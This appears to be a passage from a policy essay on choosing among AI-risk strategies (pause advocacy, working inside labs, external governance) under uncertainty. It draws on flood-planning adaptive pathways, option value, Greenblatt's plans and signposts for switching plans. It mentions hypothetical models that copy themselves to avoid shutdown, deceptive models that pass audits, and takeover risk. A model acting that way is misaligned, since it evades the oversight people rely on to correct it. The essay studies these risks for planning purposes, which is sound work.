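The model also assumes that half the effort brings about half of a pause, but a real campaign may either win a global agreement or get nothing. Suppose instead that half the effort gives half the chance of a full pause. The average result is the same, but the board can no longer count on a moderate outcome. If the half-sized campaign fails where a full-sized one would have succeeded, the regret is 28 points, the same as if the board had put everything into inside steering. The mix looks safe in the table partly because the model assumes a certain, partial success where the real outcome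 may be all or nothing.

Diminishing returns would also change the ranking. If a strategy's effect grows with the square root of the effort, half the effort achieves 71% of the full effect and a third achieves 58%. The largest regret would then be 7.6 points for equal thirds and 10 for the half-and-half mix, so the original table would undervalue spreading effort widely.

The results depend on the ranges the modeler chooses. This model assumes that a pause either helps or does nothing, but some people expect it to let a careless developer take the lead. If we add a future in which a full-sized pause raises the risk by a fifth, the largest regret of the half-and-half mix rises to 17.25, about the same as for equal thirds. If the pause raises the risk by three tenths, governance alone does best.

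Governance has the opposite advantage, because it never fails in the model, even though real laws can come too late or miss the most dangerous developers. If governance could also achieve nothing, the largest regret of a governance-only portfolio would rise from 18 to 28. The half-and-half mix would then beat equal thirds, even with the conflict that reversed their order before.

A computer could include all these possibilities at once, and many more. But the share of futures in which a portfolio fails is not the probability that it will fail. If it fails in 500 of 10,000 futures, then 5% of the combinations the analyst chose are bad for it, and the real future could easily be one of those. A large number of runs can also make guesses look like measurements. With the model here, a board member can at least check every figure with a calculator.

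The shares in the table describe the whole field's effort, not one funder's. If the field puts 80% of its effort into inside steering and 20% into pause advocacy, its largest regret is 22.4 points, and each percentage point of effort that moves from inside steering to pause advocacy lowers that regret by 0.28 points. A small foundation that wanted to bring the field closer to an even split should therefore give all its money to pause advocacy, or all of it to inside steering if the imbalance were reversed.

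## Plans that change as evidence arrives

A foundation that divides its money between pause advocacy and work inside AI labs can change the split as evidence arrives. Its board can decide now what it would do if the leading AI company lost its advantage or Congress passed a licensing law, and then watch for those events. This suits people who disagree about the risk, because they can often agree on how to respond to an event even when they disagree about how likely it is.

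In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group estimated a 25% chance that by 2030 testers would find a model able to copy itself and avoid shutdown, while the sceptics estimated 1%. Suppose someone asks both groups to support a pause that would reduce the future's value by 3% but would start only after such a finding. The expected loss is 0.75% by the concerned group's estimate and 0.03% by the sceptics'. A sceptic who would reject an immediate pause can accept this one, because they think it will probably never start.

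### How adaptive pathways work

Water planners use a method called dynamic adaptive policy pathways for decisions of this kind. They list the possible actions and work out the conditions under which each would stop being good enough, which they call its tipping point. They then draw a diagram, much like a metro map, that shows which actions they could switch to from each one. They watch indicators, called signposts, to see how close a tipping point is.

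The planners have to switch before they reach the tipping point, because the next action takes time to prepare. Suppose a plan to spend a lead on safety research needs a lead of at least three months. The lead is shrinking by half a month every month, and negotiating a joint pause takes four months. Negotiations then have to start when the lead is still five months. If the company waits until it is three, only one month will be left when the talks end. (These figures are invented.)

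The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which protects London from tidal floods, was one of the first large plans of this kind. *Lessons learned from applying adaptation pathways in flood risk management* (Bloemen, Reeder and colleagues, 2017) explains that the plan's options could cope with water levels up to 2.7 metres higher by 2100. The timetable assumes a rise of only 90 centimetres, with a new barrier in about 2070. The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* says that officials check the signposts every five years and update the plan every ten.

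*Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) reports that the first full update kept the 2070 date because the sea was rising about as fast as the planners had assumed. But the existing barrier was operating more often, which suggested that defences upstream would need raising sooner, so the deadline for that work moved from 2065 to 2050. According to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, officials will also choose the barrier's replacement by 2040 instead of 2050, to leave time for planning and approval. All the options stay open until then. The agency added a 15-year monitoring review to its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) page in August 2026.

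The Dutch Delta Programme works in a similar way. Its planners reserve land that a wider river may need, which keeps that option open but stops anyone from building there. A Signal Group of experts from research institutes reports on developments that might require a change of plan. In September 2026 the programme's second six-yearly review concluded that the Netherlands must adapt faster and cannot stay on its current course, according to *Delta Program Review Highlights the Need for Additional Measures and Decisions*, published by the regional water board HHNK.

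Bloemen and colleagues warn that small improvements to an existing approach can make it harder to switch to a very different one. Each time engineers raise a dike a little, they invest more money in the existing system and have more reason to keep it. AI regulators could face the same problem if they spent years perfecting tests for released models while the main danger moved to models that companies keep for their own use.

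AI safety plans often have only one route. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* lists eight conditions that must all hold for Google's April 2025 safety plan to work, although Google built alternatives into one of them. If each condition has an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that all eight hold is 43%. Adding a fallback for each condition that worked half the time it was needed would raise this to 66%.

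### When waiting for evidence pays

Keeping an option open means giving something up, so a planner needs to know what the option is worth. OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest that could be cleared for farming. Clearing it is permanent, but leaving it standing allows either choice later. In the meantime, people may learn that the forest is far more valuable than they thought. The quasi-option value is the benefit of making the decision with that information.

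A company deciding whether to publish a model's weights faces a similar choice, since nobody can take them back afterwards. An example with invented numbers covers two years. Publishing the model brings 10 points of benefit a year if it is safe, but does 60 points of harm in total if it is dangerous, whichever year the company publishes it. There is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, and a year of study would show whether it is.

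- Publish now: 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 60 = 4
- Never publish: 0
- Study for a year, then publish only if the model is safe: 0.8 × 10 = 8

Waiting gives up a year of benefits but still does 4 points better than the best immediate choice. With the same study available, waiting is best for anyone who puts the chance of danger above one in seven. People who put it at 20% and 80% would therefore agree to wait, while someone who puts it at 1% would publish at once.

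The gain from waiting disappears if the answer comes too late. Let *k* be the chance that the study gives a clear answer within the year. Without a clear answer, publishing in the second year would lose 4 points on average, so the company would not publish. Waiting is therefore worth 8*k* points, which is more than publishing now is worth only if *k* is above 50%. An answer is also useless if a thief posts the weights online before the study ends.

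Delay can also have irreversible effects. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered, but warming that has already happened can no longer be prevented. An AI company risks permanently losing its lead if it waits and building something it can't control if it doesn't. Waiting may also be a poor way to learn if the important evidence about alignment appears only in more capable models.

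Option value, the benefit of keeping choices open until more is known, can also be small. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value mattered considerably less than estimating the ordinary costs and benefits correctly. In choosing between AI strategies, a better estimate of how much risk a pause removes could be more useful than a well-designed schedule for revising the plan.

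### Which choices people can undo

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, repeats a warning from investment research that not every series of decisions contains a real option. A real option exists only if the chooser has a credible right to act later, a limited loss if things go badly, and a meaningful decision still to make. The choices below differ greatly on all three.

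| Choice | What people can reverse | What they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Joining a lab | The employee can resign | Any speed the work has added to the race |
| Leaving a lab | The researcher can apply to return | Months without access to unreleased models, and perhaps the employer's trust |
| Passing a law | Legislators can amend or repeal it | Time lost to weak rules |
| Starting a pause | Developers can resume training | The part of the lead that rivals have closed |
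| Releasing a model as an online service | The company can withdraw it | Harm already done, and anything rivals learned from its output |
| Publishing a model's weights | Almost nothing | Other people's copies |

Nicholas Carlini gave three reasons for moving from Google DeepMind to Anthropic in March 2025. One was that joining a company was "more easily reversible" than founding a security nonprofit or becoming an academic (Carlini, 2025, *Career Update*). He could leave a company after two months if the job went badly, but the other paths would have required at least two or three years to avoid wasting donors' money or people's time. He committed to one year and planned to reconsider his priorities after that, especially if artificial general intelligence then looked possible within a few years.

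Carlini thought nobody but him would be worse off if he left soon. That is right about a person's career, but less so about their effect on the AI race, because a company can keep using what employees contributed after they leave. Employees may also be less free to leave than they seem, since they can't meaningfully decide whether to go if they can't see a reason to. Zarkesh recognised the extent of his own motivated reasoning only after leaving Anthropic.

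An institution can benefit from being hard to close. Companies and governments won't rely on an independent auditor that might disband in two months. A founder gives up flexibility so that other people can include the organisation in their plans, and this trade-off is more worthwhile if the risk turns out to be high.

A law that expires unless legislators renew it is easier to reverse, but companies can wait for it to expire. A pause is reversible only if development can restart, which people dispute, and if the developer hasn't fallen too far behind its competitors. Irving's conditional pause limits how far the company falls behind by letting it resume if no other developer pauses.

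### Greenblatt's plans as a draft map

An existing list of plans can supply the routes for an AI pathway map. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts the plans by the level of political will and how much time for safety work it would allow. The AI Futures Project later used some of the same letters for different plans, and its Plan D is simply a race. The first three columns of the table follow Greenblatt, and the last two are suggestions about what might cause a switch between plans.

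| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work | What would allow a move up | What would force a move down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Countries cooperate closely | About 10 years | | The agreement collapses |
| B | The US government secures a lead | 1 to 3 years | Rival countries accept a slowdown that inspectors can check | The lead falls below a year |
| C | The leading company spends its lead on safety | 2 to 9 months | The government takes responsibility for the pace of development | The lead falls below two months, or the company refuses to stop |
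| D | A small team works with limited computing power | Very little | Executives let the team delay a model | Executives close the team |
| E | Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort | None | A company funds a team, or voters demand action | |

Plan A needs pause advocacy and external governance, Plan B needs a government willing to act, and Plans C and D rely on people inside AI labs to steer development. Under Plan E, those people have little to steer, so the priority is to create political will.

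Greenblatt estimates a 7% risk of AI takeover under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, so moving ten percentage points of probability from E to A would lower the overall risk by 6.8 points. He nonetheless recommends working mainly on Plans C and D, which makes the staff and leaders of AI companies especially important.

That advice depends on how likely each plan is, and it dates from October 2025. Since then, the heads of several frontier companies have called for slower development, and members of Congress have proposed bills that would let the government block dangerous models. None of those bills is law, so Plan B still isn't feasible, but its chances are probably better now than the 2025 odds suggest.

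Political will can rise suddenly. *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* expects that an AI disaster or, failing that, mass unemployment is most likely to change what politicians will consider. It urges campaigners to have plans and organisations ready for that moment. The equipment to verify a pause would also need to be ready, since a government that began developing it only after a disaster might have the will for Plan A but no way to carry it out. Developing it now is like the Dutch planners reserving land beside their rivers.

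### Six signposts

A good signpost gives people enough time to act, and it rarely misses a real change or raises a false alarm. People with different risk estimates must also be able to agree on what it shows. The following six signposts could guide decisions to switch plans.

| Signpost | Possible measure | A high reading favours | A low reading favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead between companies | Months between the leader and the next company on the same tests | Inside steering | External governance |
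| Verification technology | Share of hidden training runs that inspectors find in a trial | Pause advocacy | External governance |
| Serious loss-of-control incidents | Confirmed cases a year in which a developer could not promptly stop its own model | External governance, then pause advocacy if cases continue | Inside steering |
| Alignment audits | Share of models that pass on the first attempt, with independent auditors | Inside steering | Pause advocacy |
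| Binding law | How much power a staffed regulator has to halt training | External governance | Inside steering |
| Costly promises | Share that a company has kept when they fell due | Inside steering | External governance |

When AI law is weak or absent, that favours working inside the labs, because the companies' own staff are then the main safeguard. This judgment applies to the near term, and a campaigner could reasonably treat the absence of law as a reason to lobby harder. A low number of reported incidents is reassuring only if developers are required to report them.

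A country's lead in AI can be measured in at least two ways. Gan cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, but that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A government that relied on the lower figure would allow a four-month pause, while one that relied on the catch-up time might allow twelve months. Governments should agree on which measure to use before they have to decide how long a pause can last.

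Audit results can also mislead if a company keeps trying until a model passes. Anthropic has described a procedure in which researchers audit a model during training, rewind the training if they find signs of misalignment, and try again. If the attempts keep failing in the same way, the researchers change plans and explain why alignment doesn't seem tractable.

Suppose an audit misses one in ten misaligned models and every attempt produces a misaligned model. After seven attempts, there is a 52% chance that at least one has passed. A company should therefore publish the number of failed attempts along with the final result, and set in advance how many it will allow.

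Evidence from company promises is currently mixed. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally but later delayed pretraining for its next model. The delay shows that it will accept some delay for safety, but not that it would give up its position at the frontier. The dropped commitment is more relevant to a plan that depends on a company giving up most of its lead.

### A researcher and a funder

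A researcher who joins a lab can write down conditions for leaving before salary and friendships begin to affect the decision. These might include the company continuing to use a model after it fails an audit, or managers blocking the publication of a serious safety finding. A one-year term like Carlini's also helps, because the researcher leaves by default unless they decide again to stay. A friend outside the company can keep a copy of the conditions and ask about them when the year ends.

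A plan that makes working at a lab depend on the company's general conduct can lead to the wrong choice. *Ten people on the inside* considers a hypothetical careless developer where only about ten staff work on misalignment risk, with a minimal budget, and argues that they could still reduce the danger substantially. It also suggests that the many worried people outside the company should prepare research that such a team could use.

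As the company becomes more careless, an employee who trains its models has more reason to leave, while one of those ten may have more reason to stay. The safety researcher can better decide by checking whether the team still has computing power and can still get its findings used.

Worldview diversification, an approach associated with the foundation Open Philanthropy, means giving substantial resources to each worldview a funder finds plausible, instead of giving everything to the one that looks best. This protects a minority view from losing its funding because of a small shift in the board's opinion. Because fixed shares wouldn't reflect new evidence, the funder can adjust each worldview's share as signposts change.

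The funder could guarantee each strategy 20% of the budget and let the remaining 40% move. Suppose all of the movable money starts with inside steering, giving it 60% and the others 20% each. If inspectors show that they can find hidden training runs, half of the movable money goes to pause advocacy. If the leading company then breaks a costly promise, the other half goes to external governance. Inside steering would then have 20%, and the others 40% each.

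The guaranteed money also keeps a team ready for political openings. Suppose a small campaign team costs $200,000 a year to keep together and would take two years to rebuild after disbanding. If the funder values having the team in place during an opening at $5 million, keeping it is worthwhile when the chance of an opening is more than 4% a year. A funder who thinks openings are rarer than that can save the money, but won't have a team in place if an opening comes.

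### Companies and governments

The capability triggers in companies' safety policies, known as if-then commitments, don't require anyone to predict when a capability will arrive. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that published thresholds differ substantially between developers, and that nobody can reliably confirm when a model crosses one. They add that the third version of Anthropic's scaling policy, from February 2026, makes any slowdown conditional on rivals taking measures that others can verify. Conditional pledges like this could leave every company waiting for the others, unless outside evaluators confirmed who had met the condition.

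The right trigger for a pause depends on the company's lead over its competitors. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* considers a company following Plan C that could pause either when it might no longer be able to control a smarter model or later, once its models are capable enough to take over safety research. The roadmap's reasoning favours the later pause because it leaves more time to make the handover safe, although continuing until then adds some risk of losing control. It treats a large lead as a possible reason to slow down differently. A company's commitment to pause should therefore specify both the capability that triggers the pause and the lead it assumes.

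A pause can start too early as well as too late. Gan tests one version of the model in which safety research becomes more productive as AI improves, but older findings lose some of their value. The regulator caps the danger at about 15% a month, a level few people would accept in practice. A 12-month pause then works only if it starts between 13.5 and 15.8 months into an 18-month period of rapid progress. If it starts earlier, the findings lose value before the last models arrive, and if it starts later, the danger has already passed the cap.

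That window lasts just over two months, so a company that reviewed its signposts every quarter could miss it. With the tighter cap of about 5% that Gan uses elsewhere, no 12-month pause of this kind works. These results come from assumed numbers, but they show why a promise to pause "when necessary" is too vague.

A government can't act on a trigger unless it is already able to respond. Mengesha and colleagues recommend capability-based planning, which starts from what officials would have to do in a crisis. Suppose an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Officials can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge and what law would let it shut those computers down, without having to agree on how likely this is.

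The researchers tested the approach on scenarios involving loss of control, concentration of power, and biological and cyber attacks. They assessed 13 of 65 possible government capabilities. Responding to some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13, so a government could prepare well in most areas and still fail because of one gap. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most decision rules. The researchers rated the capabilities themselves, with at most two ratings for each, so the ranking is weak evidence about which to develop first.

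The paper deliberately leaves out when a government should act. Legislators could set triggers based on incident reports. California has required these reports since January 2026 and the European Union since 2 August, and New York will require them from January 2027. One confirmed loss of control might lead to an immediate inspection and a temporary halt for that model. A second within a year, at any developer, might halt all training above a certain size until inspectors had reported. The government would need legal power to give these orders, which several of the bills in Congress would provide.

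### How adaptive plans fail

A decision-maker can quietly move a threshold when it becomes inconvenient. Changing a plan isn't wrong in itself. When the Environment Agency changed several deadlines in its Thames plan, it published the old and new dates with its reasons, and the main changes required earlier action. But a company can also cite new evidence when it raises a threshold just before its next model would cross it. Outsiders could trust such changes more if they applied only to models whose training had not begun, and if independent evaluators had to approve them.

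*Technology Speed Limits* proves that, within its model, an adaptive speed limit is the only robust rule a regulator would still want to follow at every later stage. The proof assumes a regulator who cares about society as a whole, so it doesn't cover one who gives in to pressure from an industry or an election campaign.

People may also change their behaviour because they know a trigger exists. Bloemen and colleagues describe farmers who hesitate to expand while the government has not decided whether to increase the fresh water supply. This delay is useful because it stops the farmers from becoming more dependent on water. A known AI threshold could instead do harm by encouraging developers to finish a large training run before the rule applies, or to stop just below the limit.

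Ambiguous evidence is a problem even when everyone is honest. The flow of Dutch rivers varies so much from year to year that the effect of rapid climate change on peak flows could take three or four decades to show up in the records. Evidence about AI risk can also be ambiguous, because serious incidents are rare and a deceptive model may pass the same audit as a safe one.

Using two signposts helps, but it matters whether the plan requires one warning or both. Suppose each signpost misses 30% of real dangers and raises a false alarm 10% of the time, independently of the other. Acting when either one gives a warning misses 9% of dangers and produces false alarms 19% of the time. Requiring both cuts false alarms to 1% but misses 51% of dangers. One warning should therefore be enough for a step that is easy to undo, such as an inspection or a two-week halt. Giving up a lead that a company could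 never recover needs stronger evidence, unless the danger is also irreversible and imminent.

Speed is the hardest problem. Bloemen and colleagues find that adaptive pathways seem to work best for gradual trends such as sea level rise. A check every five years suits the Thames, but the period of rapid AI progress in Gan's scenario lasts only 18 months. If a signpost appears two months before the danger and a government takes three months to respond, the response will come too late, however accurate the signpost is.

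In that case officials would have to act before the signpost appeared, or change the default so that development stops unless evidence shows that the next step is safe. Slow or unclear evidence would then delay development rather than let a catastrophe happen. Someone who puts the risk at 1% will object that development might stay stopped for years while the evidence is unclear. The faster AI is likely to change, the less a conditional plan helps a board avoid arguing about how large the risk is.
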